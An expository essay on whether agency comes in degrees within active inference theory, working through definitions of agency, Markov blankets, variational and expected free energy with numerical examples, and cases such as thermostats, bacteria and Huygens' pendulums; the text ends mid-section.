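# Graded agency in active inference

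## What is active inference, and what could it mean for agency to come in degrees?

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have developed since the mid-2000s. According to the theory, when an organism's senses do not match its expectations, it can either change the expectations or act to bring its sensory input closer to them. Both responses lower a single quantity, variational free energy, which measures how badly a model of the world fits sensory input. Friston first proposed the theory for the brain, but the mathematics does not refer to neurons, and researchers have since applied it to single cells, swarms and robots. Some also use it to rank these systems by agency, meaning their capacity to act on their surroundings in pursuit of their own goals or norms.

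A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches on the heating when the reading falls below a set point. A bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of a nutrient by changing how often its flagella reverse their rotation. A person planning a journey compares trains and connections before leaving the house. All three respond to what they sense, and their responses change what they sense next. They may differ in kind, so that only some of them are agents, or they may all have agency to different degrees. The answer depends on what agency is and what it means to have more or less of it, and researchers disagree about both.

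### A permissive and a demanding definition

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long used a permissive definition of an agent. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes the range of systems that such definitions include: a thermostat with one rule, a robot vacuum that tracks where it has already cleaned, a robot taxi that uses a model of the city to find a route that meets a deadline, and a taxi that also scores routes for cost and comfort. Some definitions in biology are nearly as broad. *Mind Everywhere* (2026), a defence of goal-directed language for cells and tissues, defines an agent as a system that can promote its goals, so a cell or a social group can be an agent.

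*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives a much more demanding definition. An agent must have individuality, which means that it produces and maintains the distinction between itself and its surroundings, rather than relying on an observer to draw that distinction for convenience. It must also show interactional asymmetry, which means that it adjusts the terms of its exchange with the environment in a way that the environment typically does not. Finally, it must have normativity, which means that it regulates the exchange according to norms that arise from its own organisation, and can succeed or fail by those norms.

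Their examples show that a system can meet some of the three conditions without meeting the others. A cell undergoing passive osmosis has individuality and may benefit from the process, but it is not the source of what happens. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of the tremor, but no norm guides the movement. When a cat warms her kitten, the warming satisfies a norm of the kitten's body, but the cat is the source of it. A bacterium swimming up a nutrient gradient meets all three conditions, since it builds its own membrane, powers its own movement and depends on the result for its survival.

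The asymmetry condition took the most effort to work out. A gliding bird and a cliff diver both meet it because they change the conditions of their coupling with the environment, the bird with a slight wing movement and the diver with a jump, and then let physics carry them. Energy use cannot be the test, because the bird spends almost none of its own energy and still steers. Statistical measures of influence are not much better, since they would hardly distinguish the diver from someone who fell off the same cliff.

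A thermostat does badly by these standards. A factory assembled it, its owner chose the set point, and its continued existence does not depend on whether the room reaches 20 degrees. Barandiaran and colleagues do not limit agency to living things, and allow that patterns of brain activity, or even social habits, could qualify if they sustained themselves through their interactions with an environment. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) takes an intermediate position, with a thinner version of normativity that consists only in a system's use of stored information in its later interactions. Whether the thermostat counts as an agent thus depends largely on who may supply the boundary and the goal. If an engineer or an observer may supply them, the thermostat is a very simple agent.

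### Four claims behind the word "graded"

Neither definition settles whether agency comes in degrees. Authors have meant at least four different things by saying that it does, and evidence for one of these claims is often irrelevant to the others.

The simplest account of graded agency places every system on a single scale. Michael Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) proposes an "axis of persuadability", which orders systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. Changing a mechanical clock's behaviour requires altering its hardware. For a simple homeostatic circuit, such as a thermostat, it is enough to change the set point that encodes its goal. Animals respond to signals and training, and an argument can lead human beings to change their plans and values. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) uses this spectrum to study very simple artificial organisms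 and concludes that agency is "not all or nothing".

An advantage of the axis is that one can test a system's position on it by trying the gentler intervention and seeing whether it works. But the axis measures how others can influence a system, which need not match how well the system pursues its own goals. For example, a person who can't be persuaded by any argument does not obviously have less agency than someone who is persuaded by every argument.

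Other authors use several scales. Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system's agency by a profile of five features: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the surrounding world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, also suggests treating agency as a set of dimensions that can be more or less developed. On this view, "more agency" has a clear meaning only when one system scores at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on some. For example, a chess program plans many moves ahead but affects only the position on a board, while a bacterium doesn't plan but moves through its environment. To say which has more agency, we would have to weight the dimensions and justify the weights.

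An account of agency can also combine degrees with a sharp line. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into three classes by how they transform their input. Class I systems have no memory. Their output is the input multiplied by a gain, plus noise, so one could work back from output to input. Class II systems have internal states and transform the input irreversibly, but by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule changes with the system's own activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class is not sufficient for agency.

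Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which are also on/off devices, in Class II. Their formal definition favours Class II, because the switch is on at both 12 and 17 degrees, so its position does not identify the room's temperature. Both classes fall below the threshold for agency, so their conclusion about the thermostat still holds. However, the inconsistency suggests that real devices are harder to sort by these definitions than the three classes imply.

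Barandiaran and colleagues' definition has a similar structure, although their critics tend to read it as all-or-nothing. A system that fails one of the three conditions is not an agent, but normativity can be stronger or weaker, and the degree of agency above the threshold depends on how a system deals with space and time. The bacterium *E. coli* senses only a concentration that rises and falls, and has no access to its own displacement. Honey bees may find the hive by restoring an ordered sequence of retinal snapshots. Some insects, mammals and birds use distances, and people add symbolic representations of both space and time. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still traces a progression of this kind, from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

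Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices about the system's boundary, the causal variables, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adaptation. A person with a stick can be one system or two, depending on where one draws the boundary. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal, and a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. Excluding such goals as meaningless requires a further principle, because the behaviour alone does not rule them out.

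Kagan and colleagues reject this view because it would make agency a property of the perspective rather than the system. That seems too quick, since the speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists agree on it once they have fixed the frame. The weak point of Abel and colleagues' argument is that they call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave for later work both a formal definition of frames and a principle for choosing among them. Barandiaran and colleagues had already given a reason not to treat boundaries as arbitrary. If an observer has to draw the boundary of every agent, then someone has to draw the observer's boundary, and so on without end.

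Contextual agency is compatible with each of the other claims, since a chosen frame could yield a yes or no, a single number or a profile. It matters particularly for active inference because the theory's mathematics begins with a boundary.

### The loop and the blanket

The theory describes the perception-action loop, in which sensing guides action and action changes what a system senses next. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2025) breaks this loop into four steps. The state of the world produces a sensory state. The sensory state and the memory from the previous moment produce a new memory state. Memory determines the action. The action and the current state of the world then produce the next state of the world.

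A thermostat illustrates all four. Suppose it turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. At 20 degrees, it should leave the heating on if it is already on and off if it is already off, so the temperature reading alone doesn't determine what to do. The thermostat therefore needs one bit of memory, which the position of its switch can provide. The heating warms the room, which changes the reading and completes the loop.

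*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) treats the closed loop as the defining property of a physical AI agent, as opposed to an AI system without a body in an environment. But such loops are very common. Chen and Prokopenko apply the same scheme to the Ising model, a textbook model of a magnet in which each atom has a spin pointing up or down. Each atom "senses" an energy that depends on how far its spin agrees with those of its neighbours, and it "acts" by flipping or not flipping. Few people would call the atom an agent, so if it has a closed loop, the loop may be necessary for agency but cannot be sufficient.

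To say what is inside the loop and what is outside, active inference uses the Markov blanket. This is the set of sensory and active states that lie between a system's internal states and the external ones. The condition on it is statistical: given the blanket, inside and outside are independent of each other,

p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket).

In the thermostat, the thermometer reading is the sensory state and the signal to the heater is the active state. Someone who knows both would learn nothing more about the room's temperature by inspecting the circuit between them, at least in an idealised device. Having a Markov blanket is thus much less demanding than the individuality that Barandiaran and colleagues require, which is that a system make its own boundary, as a cell makes its membrane. A device built in a factory can have a statistical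 boundary too. Abel and colleagues mention the blanket only as one of several valid ways for an observer to draw a system's boundary.

### Surprisal and free energy

A system behind a blanket has no direct access to the causes of what it senses, so the theory gives it a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. If s is the hidden state and o is the observation, the model is p(o, s) = p(o | s) p(s), where p(s) is the prior probability of the hidden state and p(o | s) is the probability of the observation given that state. The model also implies a total probability p(o) for each observation, and the observation's surprisal is −ln p(o). An observation with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero, and an observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.693 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015),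 in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, warn against confusing surprisal with the feeling of surprise.

Surprisal can be hard to compute, because p(o) is a sum over every possible hidden state. With thirty yes-or-no causes there are already more than a billion combinations. Variational free energy gets round the problem with a second distribution, q(s), which stands for the system's current beliefs about the hidden state. "Belief" means no more here than a probability that the system's internal states encode. The definition is

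F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(o, s) ],

with the sum running over the hidden states. Since p(o, s) equals p(s | o) p(o), and since the probabilities in q add up to one, the expression separates into two parts:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o).

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the beliefs q(s) are from the posterior p(s | o), the distribution that Bayes' rule would give after the observation. The second part is the surprisal. The divergence is never negative, because the logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1. The sum of q ln(p/q) is then at most the sum of q(p/q − 1), which is at most zero, and the divergence is minus the first sum. The free energy F is therefore an upper bound on the surprisal, and the two are equal exactly when the beliefs match the posterior.

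A small example shows how the two parts add up to F. An organism's model has a prior probability of 0.9 for food. The probability of a smell is 0.8 if food is present and 0.2 if it isn't. The organism smells nothing. Under the model, the probability of no smell is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the surprisal is −ln 0.26, or 1.347 nats. If the organism keeps its belief in food at 0.9, the divergence of that belief from the posterior is 0.124 and F is 1.471. If it applies Bayes' rule instead, its belief in food drops to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, the divergence falls to zero, and F falls to 1.347.

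Revising its beliefs further cannot lower F, because the organism has still smelled nothing, an outcome to which its model gave a probability of only 0.26. If it moves to another spot where the same model applies, the probability of a smell is 0.74. If it then detects the smell, F is 0.362 while its belief in food is still at the prior value of 0.9, and falls to 0.301, the surprisal of the smell, once it updates the belief to 0.97. Action can therefore change the surprisal itself by changing what the organism senses, whereas perception only closes the gap between the surprisal and its upper bound, F.

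If the model had instead given food a prior probability of 0.1, the figures would be reversed. The absence of the smell would have a probability of 0.74 and a surprisal of 0.301, while the smell would have a surprisal of 1.347. Such an organism would lower its free energy by staying away from the smell of food. In active inference, the prior is both a forecast of what will happen and a statement of what the organism is to bring about.

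McGregor and colleagues suggest the word "expectance" to cover both prediction and intention, and they observe that the usual phrase, that agents act to make their predictions come true, hides the difference. If an arm stays still, someone who merely predicted that it would move will naturally correct the prediction, while someone who intended to move it will push harder. Their model uses two distributions to separate belief from desire, which adds little computation. This prior matters a good deal for the question of agency because it is where the norms enter. It may come from evolution, from an engineer, or only from the scientist who wrote down the model, and Barandiaran and colleagues would not treat these cases alike.

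### From a theory of the brain to a principle about things

The idea that perception is a kind of unconscious inference goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century. The free energy formula came to neuroscience from machine learning, where Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used it in 1995 to train a neural network they named the Helmholtz machine. In 2006 Friston, James Kilner and Lee Harrison published *A free energy principle for the brain*, which explained both perception and action as ways of minimizing free energy. Three years later, in *Reinforcement learning or active inference?*, Friston, Jean Daunizeau and Stefan Kiebel simulated an agent that learned to drive a car up a steep hill without a reward signal, by fulfilling expectations about the car's path. A 2010 review by Friston presented the principle as a candidate for a unified theory of the brain. His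 2013 paper *Life as we know it* extended the argument beyond the brain by introducing Markov blankets and simulating a "primordial soup" of interacting particles. It claimed that any system with a Markov blanket that persists in a changing environment will appear to model that environment and act on it.

The word "energy" here is an analogy. F is the difference between an expected energy, the average of −ln p(o, s) under the current beliefs, and the entropy of those beliefs. For the organism that smells nothing and does not revise its beliefs, that is 1.796 minus 0.325, which again gives 1.471. Thermodynamic free energy has the same form, an energy minus a multiple of an entropy, and Chen and Prokopenko point out that anything of this form can be called a free energy. But thermodynamic free energy is measured in joules and concerns a physical system's capacity to do work, while F is measured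 in nats and concerns the fit between beliefs, a model and an observation. The two are linked in some ways, because processing information uses energy. Chen and Prokopenko object that minimising variational free energy does not explicitly weigh the informational benefit against the energy used, so a low F does not show that an organism uses its food efficiently.

A second distinction, more important for what follows, is between the free energy principle and models built with active inference. The principle is the general claim that any system that stays distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising variational free energy. In a 2018 interview, Friston compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics and said that it cannot be falsified, and that one can only ask whether measurable systems conform to it. An active inference model specifies hidden states,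 probabilities and actions for a particular system, and it can predict that system's behaviour well or badly. If such a model fits the swimming of a bacterium, this is evidence for the model but little evidence about the principle. Even if the principle is true, the bacterium may only behave as if it carries out the calculation.

McGregor and colleagues built a nearly minimal model. Their agent lives on a ring of cells, one of which contains a chemical source. It has a sensor that reads high or low and a motor with which it tries to move one way or the other round the ring. Its "desire" is a probability distribution concentrated on a chosen spot. The system is simple enough for exact Bayesian inference, so the approximation can be checked directly against it. They concede that in the general case minimising F is not much easier than exact inference, and that the method becomes practical only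 under further assumptions about the environment and how the agent represents it. They add that the equations are not specific to agents. The same equations describe any two coupled systems, and the theorist reads beliefs and intentions into one of them. The agent also picks only one movement at a time. To compare longer courses of action, a system has to score outcomes it has not yet observed, and the theory does this with another quantity, expected free energy.

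## How does planning turn a feedback loop into a decision-maker?

A thermostat responds to the temperature it has just measured. It doesn't represent how warm the room would be in an hour with the heating on or off, so it has no alternatives to compare. In active inference, a planner can compare alternatives because its generative model also covers how hidden states change over time and how those changes depend on policies, the courses of action open to the system. The planner still senses and acts in a closed loop, but its actions depend on a forecast.

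### Choosing among policies

Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, set out such a model for time that advances in steps. For two steps, with π standing for a policy, it reads

P(o, s, π) = P(π) P(s₁) P(o₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, π) P(o₂ | s₂),

and each further step adds another pair of terms. The likelihood, P(o | s), works as before. The transition term, P(s₂ | s₁, π), gives the probability of each next state under the action that the policy prescribes. A separate prior over future outcomes, P(o), holds the preferences, and ln P(o) does the work that utility does in economics.

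Policies have probabilities as well:

P(π) = exp(−γ G(π)) / Σ exp(−γ G(π′)),

where the sum runs over all the policies π′ that the agent considers. G(π) is the expected free energy of the policy, and lower values are better. The positive number γ, the precision, sets how sharply the choice favours the better policies. With a precision near zero all policies are about equally probable, and with a very high one the agent almost always follows the best.

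As observations come in, the agent revises these probabilities to be proportional to exp(−F(π) − γ G(π)), where F(π) is the variational free energy of the observations so far, assuming the agent has been following π. A policy is thus the agent's hypothesis about its own behaviour, and it becomes more probable the better it fits past observations and the better the outcomes it is expected to lead to. The agent then averages the predictions of all its policies, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action that brings the next outcome closest to that average. Friston and colleagues compare this last step to a motor reflex.

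In a simulation of the model, a rat starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze and may make two moves. One of the two upper arms holds a reward, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. Once in an upper arm, the rat cannot leave. A reward has a utility of 3, an unrewarded visit to an upper arm −3, and everything else zero. Visiting an upper arm without seeing the cue first therefore has an expected utility of about zero, no better than visiting the cue. For about the first 20 of 32 trials, the rat went to the cue and then to the reward. The reward had stayed in the same place since the first few trials, and once the rat was confident of this, it began to go there directly.

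### Risk, ambiguity and the value of a look

Utility alone would not have sent the rat to the cue. The expected free energy contains something more. For each future step it is

G = KL[Q(o | π) || P(o)] + Σ Q(s | π) H[P(o | s)],

where Q(o | π) and Q(s | π) are the outcomes and states that the agent predicts under the policy. The first term, the risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes diverge from the preferred ones. The second, the ambiguity, is the average entropy H of the observation when the state is known, in other words how noisy the agent's evidence would be.

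The same quantity has another form. The divergence in the first term equals −Σ Q(o | π) ln P(o) minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. Taking the ambiguity away from that entropy leaves the mutual information between states and outcomes, which is the amount the agent expects to learn. So

G = −(expected log preference) − (expected information gain).

Suppose that food is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An animal can look and get a reading of "left" or "right" that is correct 90% of the time, or it can stay put and get no reading. It has no preference among these three outcomes, so each has a prior probability of one third. Its uncertainty about where the food is falls from ln 2, or 0.693 nats, to 0.325 nats after either reading, so looking gains 0.368 nats of information and staying put gains none. The preference term is ln 3, or 1.099 nats, for both policies. Subtracting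 the information gain from it gives a G of about 0.73 for looking and 1.10 for staying put.

With a precision of 1, the animal looks with probability 0.59. With a precision of 8, the probability is 0.95.

The other form gives the same totals but divides them differently. Looking has a risk of 0.405 and an ambiguity of 0.325. Staying put has no ambiguity, because the animal knows it will get no reading, so its whole score of 1.099 is risk. "Risk" and "ambiguity" are technical terms, and their everyday meanings can mislead. Nothing bad can happen to an animal that stays put here, and its risk is high only because it is certain of an outcome to which its preferences assigned a probability of one in three.

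Preferences can also outweigh curiosity. If the animal finds looking unpleasant, so that its preferences make getting no reading 1.65 times as probable as getting either reading, looking scores 0.5 nats worse on preferences and gains only 0.368 nats of information. The probability of looking falls to 0.47 at a precision of 1 and to 0.26 at a precision of 8. Higher precision makes the animal choose the better-scoring option more consistently, whether that option is looking or not looking.

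### Confidence and the sense of agency

Precision can be something the agent infers, rather than a constant the modeller picks. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) had earlier treated it this way and connected it with agency. The paper distinguishes an action, which is a physical event, from the agent's beliefs about what it will do, and holds that these beliefs constitute a sense of agency. This claim is about how a system represents its own control, so it does not imply that the system has much control, or that a system without such beliefs has none.

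Their agent has goals only for its final state. It scores a policy by the divergence D between the final states it could reach and the final states it wants, with no term for ambiguity. This score also has two parts, expected utility and the entropy of the final states, so an agent that is indifferent among outcomes will keep its options open. Empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes, is a related idea. Precision represents the agent's confidence that its goals are within reach. With the settings they used, the inferred precision is 8/(1 + D), with D averaged over the policies and states that the agent thinks likely. An agent that expects to miss its goals by 1 nat has a precision of 4, and one that expects to miss by 3 nats has a precision of 2.

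In a simulated game of 16 rounds, the agent held a low offer that could disappear at any time or be replaced by a high one, and it had to decide how long to wait. When the high offer came in the eleventh round, the agent accepted it, and the precision rose steeply and stayed at its maximum until the end. When the low offer disappeared instead, the precision dropped and stayed low until the last round. Friston and colleagues liken these rises and falls to the firing of neurons that release dopamine.

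This result makes precision an awkward measure of agency. Once the agent has accepted the high offer, nothing it does can change the outcome, yet its precision is at its highest. Precision tracks whether things will turn out as the agent wants, which can happen because the agent has control or because it no longer needs any. In the other game, the agent became more and more inclined to accept the offer after it had gone, although accepting was futile. The modellers had allowed only policies that include an acceptance at some point, so the agent could not believe that there was nothing to do.

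### Which parts of the model come in degrees?

At least four quantities in these models can vary: how far ahead the agent plans, how precise its beliefs about policies are, how rich its world model is, and how strong its preferences are. The two papers link some of them to agency, but neither uses them to rank systems.

Temporal depth is the most natural candidate, because a system with a depth of zero cannot compare futures. Friston and colleagues trace the ability to plan and explore to the explicit representation of future states. But the number of possible action sequences, or policies, grows quickly with depth. With four places to go, two moves make 16 sequences and three make 64. The rat in the maze considered only ten, because it cannot leave the upper arms once it enters them. In the game of offers, accepting or refusing in each of 16 rounds would make 65,536 sequences, but the modellers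 reduced them to 16 by allowing only one acceptance. The depth of a modelled agent therefore depends a good deal on whoever shortened its list of policies, whereas an animal that plans 16 steps ahead has to shorten the list itself.

The two models also differ in richness. The rat's model has eight hidden states (four places combined with two possible reward locations), and the rat's observations in the maze leave some of them uncertain. The game has five states, all of which the agent can see. A richer model lets an agent distinguish more situations, but none of these papers proposes measuring degrees of agency by the number of states.

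Preferences are more closely connected to agency. According to the 2017 paper, they make inference and action purposeful and define an agent by the states it tends to occupy. Stronger preferences make the agent pursue particular outcomes more and seek information less. It is less clear that they make it more of an agent, since an animal that never stops to look may be worse at getting what it wants.

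The 2013 paper ties precision to the sense of agency, but higher precision is not always better. With zero precision, the agent has no basis for choosing one policy over another, which Friston and colleagues tentatively compare to Parkinson's disease. When precision is too high, the agent's goals distort its perception, because in this model expected success also biases beliefs about the present state. The paper suggests a parallel between this distortion and the false perceptions of schizophrenia. The best precision depends on the situation, so ranking agents by precision would put some malfunctioning ones at the top.

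When two policies offer the same information, a choice between them depends only on the precision multiplied by the difference in expected utility. An observer therefore cannot tell an agent with strong preferences and low precision from one with weak preferences and high precision. An experimenter can separate them by offering policies that differ in how much information they provide, because precision multiplies both the information and utility terms of a policy's score, while the strength of preferences affects only the utility term.

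### Where does expected free energy come from?

Despite its name, expected free energy differs from the free energy that an agent expects to have later. A system that minimises free energy now therefore need not minimise expected free energy too, and curiosity does not follow from the general principle. After a future observation, the agent would update its beliefs, and its free energy would then equal the surprisal of that observation. Averaged over the possible observations, this is just the preference term. In the example with the two doors, the average is 1.099 for both looking and staying put, so an animal that minimised it would have no reason to look. Expected free energy uses the beliefs from before the observation in one place where the ordinary free energy would use the updated ones, and this substitution produces the information gain term.

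Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley pressed this objection in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021), arguing that the natural extension of free energy into the future discourages exploration. In the 2017 model, the preference for policies with low expected free energy is a prior belief. The agent's inferences about its policies are correct given that prior, but an agent with a different prior would infer just as correctly and might not be curious.

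Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, reach a similar conclusion from a wider comparison. The first kind of free energy describes a trade-off in which a decision-maker with limited capacity maximises its expected utility minus a penalty for deliberation, which grows as its choices depart from its habits. The second kind, variational free energy, measures error when fitting a distribution of beliefs to a fixed target. It doesn't supply goals, so active inference has to build them into the target, and Gottwald and Braun find two ways of doing so in the literature. One multiplies the preferred outcomes directly into the generative model. This approach is a special case of control as inference, an older machine learning method in which the agent assumes that it will succeed and infers what it must have done. The more popular way adds expected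 free energy as a value function, which they call hand-crafted.

Gottwald and Braun add that this value function depends on the very beliefs the agent is fitting, so the target changes during the fit. Practitioners avoid this by having perception minimise one free energy and the choice of policy another. The 2017 paper, however, presents perception, action and learning as minimising the same quantity. Gottwald and Braun conclude that the combined process is not a single inference. In their simulations of movement on a grid, the agent behaved quite differently depending on whether the changing target was taken into account.

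Gottwald and Braun's normative objection concerns the ambiguity term, because they doubt that anything beyond the predicted outcomes should matter to a planner. Suppose that the animal can also consult a broken instrument that shows "left" or "right" at random. It expects half the readings to be "left" and half "right", just as it does from a real look, and it likes the readings from both sources equally well. The two options differ only in ambiguity, which is 0.693 for the broken instrument and 0.325 for the look.

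The information is valuable because the animal may use it later. If it looks and opens the door that the reading indicates, it finds the food 90% of the time instead of 50%. A planner can count this benefit without a special term for information if its policies can include instructions such as "open whichever door the reading shows". The policies of the 2017 model cannot include such instructions because they are fixed sequences of actions. The information term makes up for this by assigning value to looking before the agent has worked out how to use the result. This is a reasonable workaround for a planner of limited depth.

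The same point applies to a comparison in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024). In this version of the maze, one upper arm pays $1,000 for each of two steps spent there and the other costs $1,000, and the agent may leave either. The active inference agent visits the cue first and is certain to end with $1,000. The reward-maximising agent has no basis for choosing its first move, because every place has an expected reward of zero, and it wastes a quarter of its first moves by staying in the centre. But that expected reward covers only the next step. Over both steps, leaving the centre is worth $1,000 on average and staying is worth nothing, so a reward maximiser that planned both steps would leave.

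The other agent would still be indifferent between the cue and a blind visit to an upper arm, which leads to $2,000 or nothing. The active inference agent differs here because it avoids the risk of a loss. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the rewards, such as counting the loss as $1,001, would make the other agent just as cautious. They argue for active inference on the grounds that adjusting rewards by hand becomes impractical in complicated environments.

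### A canonical description of agency?

Da Costa and colleagues also argue, more ambitiously, that expected free energy is a canonical description of how macroscopic biological agents behave, and they derive it without variational free energy. If this claim held, it would answer the objection about origins. They assume that the agent and its environment evolve together as a random process, that the possible histories of this process are countable, and that the agent is "precise". An agent is precise in this sense if a sufficiently detailed account of external events determines everything it senses and does, which is different from the precision γ in the earlier models.

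Let h be the agent's history, a its future actions, and s and o the courses of external events and observations. The rules of probability allow one to write −ln P(a | h) as an average of four logarithms. Two of them cancel if the agent is precise, which leaves

−ln P(a | h) = E[ln P(s | a, h) − ln P(s, o | h)],

where E is the average over what would happen if the agent took those actions. The right-hand side is an expected free energy, with risk now defined over external events instead of outcomes. The more probable a course of action, the lower its expected free energy, and this holds as an identity, whatever the agent is like inside.

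This generality has drawbacks. The paper interprets P(s, o | h), the probability of what will happen given the history, as the agent's preferences. By that definition, a person who usually misses the train prefers to miss it. The derivation also starts by dividing states into those the agent has agency over and those it does not, so the result cannot be used to determine which systems have any agency. Da Costa and colleagues introduce the assumption of precision to distinguish people from small particles, but by their own account it holds for anything that obeys classical mechanics, including a thermostat.

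The derivation also doesn't support the ambiguity term. If external events fix the observations, then P(o | s) is 1 for one series of observations and 0 for all others, so its entropy is zero and ambiguity vanishes in exactly the case the proof covers. Ambiguity returns when an agent's model is coarser than the world, as when a reading is right only 90% of the time, but the paper explicitly leaves the agent's representations out of the derivation. The simulated agents that plan and look for cues use such coarser models, and for them the ambiguity term remains the modeller's choice, as Gottwald and Braun maintained.

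Da Costa and colleagues present the generality as an advantage. Any reinforcement learning agent (one that learns to maximise a reward) that meets their assumptions behaves like some active inference agent, so researchers can restate rival models in one language and see where they differ. The generality is a drawback for ranking systems by agency, however, because an agent that plans two moves ahead and one that plans two hundred both satisfy the identity exactly. Their models differ in horizon, predictions and preferences, which researchers cannot identify in a real system from the formula alone.

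## What separates a stone, a pendulum and an agent in the physics of the theory?

The free energy principle covers anything with a Markov blanket, and almost anything with a boundary seems to have one. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, show how to find the blanket of a pebble. The molecules on its surface can serve as sensory states, the molecules next to them as active states, and the rest of the pebble as internal states. The surroundings never affect the active layer directly, and the core can affect the surroundings only through the layers around it. If a blanket were enough for agency, the pebble would be an agent, and we would learn nothing about cells by calling them agents.

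Their remedy is to require operational closure. The processes of an operationally closed system make one another possible, as when a cell's metabolism builds the membrane that keeps the metabolism going. This condition would exclude pebbles, which have no such processes, along with thermostats and robots. It resembles the individuality that Barandiaran and colleagues require. Other theorists have tried to draw the line by whether a system plans, or by which of its states influence which others.

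### Two pendulums on one beam

In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step. Each swing moves the beam slightly, and the beam nudges the other pendulum. If someone holds the beam still, the clocks no longer affect each other.

In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues treat the beam as a Markov blanket, assuming that the pendulums' motions are independent given the beam's motion. One pendulum then counts as the inside and the other as the outside. Because they swing in step, each one's state carries information about the other's, and in this sense each is a model of the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this "mere active inference".

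Mutual information measures how much an observer can learn about one pendulum's state from the other's. Suppose the observer records only whether each pendulum is left or right of centre, and each spends half its time on each side. If they are always on opposite sides, the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If they are on opposite sides 90% of the time, it is 0.368 nats. The animal with two doors gained the same amount of information about its food from a look that was right 90% of the time, but unlike the pendulum, it can use the information to choose a door.

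Kirchhoff and colleagues deny that the pendulums are autonomous, roughly because a pendulum cannot change how it relates to its surroundings. They also argue that the pendulums are confined to the present because they form a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. But this property does not separate pendulums from planners, because in the planning models of active inference each state also depends only on the previous state and the policy. A planner can take the past and future into account only because its present state includes memories and forecasts.

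### What would make a pendulum autonomous?

For "adaptive active inference", a system needs a generative model with temporal depth, and it must compare several courses of action and select the one with the lowest expected free energy. Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine pendulums that can jump from beam to beam. Such a pendulum would look for beams whose tiny movements revealed other pendulums, and its model would have to include pendulums it had not yet encountered. They count only adaptive active inference as autonomy because they define autonomy as the capacity to regulate one's own interior in a changing environment, which they think requires anticipating the results of one's actions.

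Their main example is an animal that cannot swim, standing on a riverbank. It cannot safely learn about deep water by trying it, so it needs some expectation about the result before it moves. Natural selection can supply one, since the animals that go in drown and the survivors' descendants keep away from the edge. But a simple reflex to back away from running water would protect the animal just as well, and it would not require the animal to compare possible futures. The example therefore shows that evolution can build foresight into the behaviour of an animal that may have none itself.

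The general argument has the same difficulty. Kirchhoff and colleagues reason that living things must have models with temporal depth because they keep variables such as temperature within bounds, but a thermostat does this without comparing alternatives. Adaptive active inference may exclude some organisms if it requires a real comparison between policies, and may include some thermostats if it requires only behaviour that matches what such a comparison would select.

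This kind of autonomy can also come and go within one life. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a place to attach itself, then digests much of its own brain. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe this as a change from adaptive to mere active inference. They suggest that the ultimate aim of an adaptive system is to become like a Huygens pendulum, in a world so predictable that it has nothing left to decide. On that view, organisms plan in order to reach a settled existence, so a successful organism may end up with less autonomy than a struggling one.

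### Inert and active particles

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, draw the distinctions in terms of physics instead. They call any system with a suitable blanket a "particle", whatever its size. Its internal states μ, active states a and sensory states s, together with the external states η, change over time as follows:

dη/dt = fη(η, s, a) + noise

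ds/dt = fs(η, s, a) + noise

da/dt = fa(s, a, μ) + noise

dμ/dt = fμ(s, a, μ) + noise

Each function f gives the direction in which the states would move without noise. Internal states do not appear in the equations for the external and sensory states, and external states do not appear in the equations for the active and internal states. Internal and external states therefore influence each other only through the blanket.

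A particle must have at least one internal state, and its most likely internal path, the course its internal states take over time, must correspond to a probability distribution over external paths. Friston and colleagues interpret this correspondence as a belief about the outside. The requirement is modest, since even the interior of a rock carries information about past weather in its temperature, which rises and falls some time after the surface temperature does. Geologists use temperatures in deep boreholes to estimate past climates.

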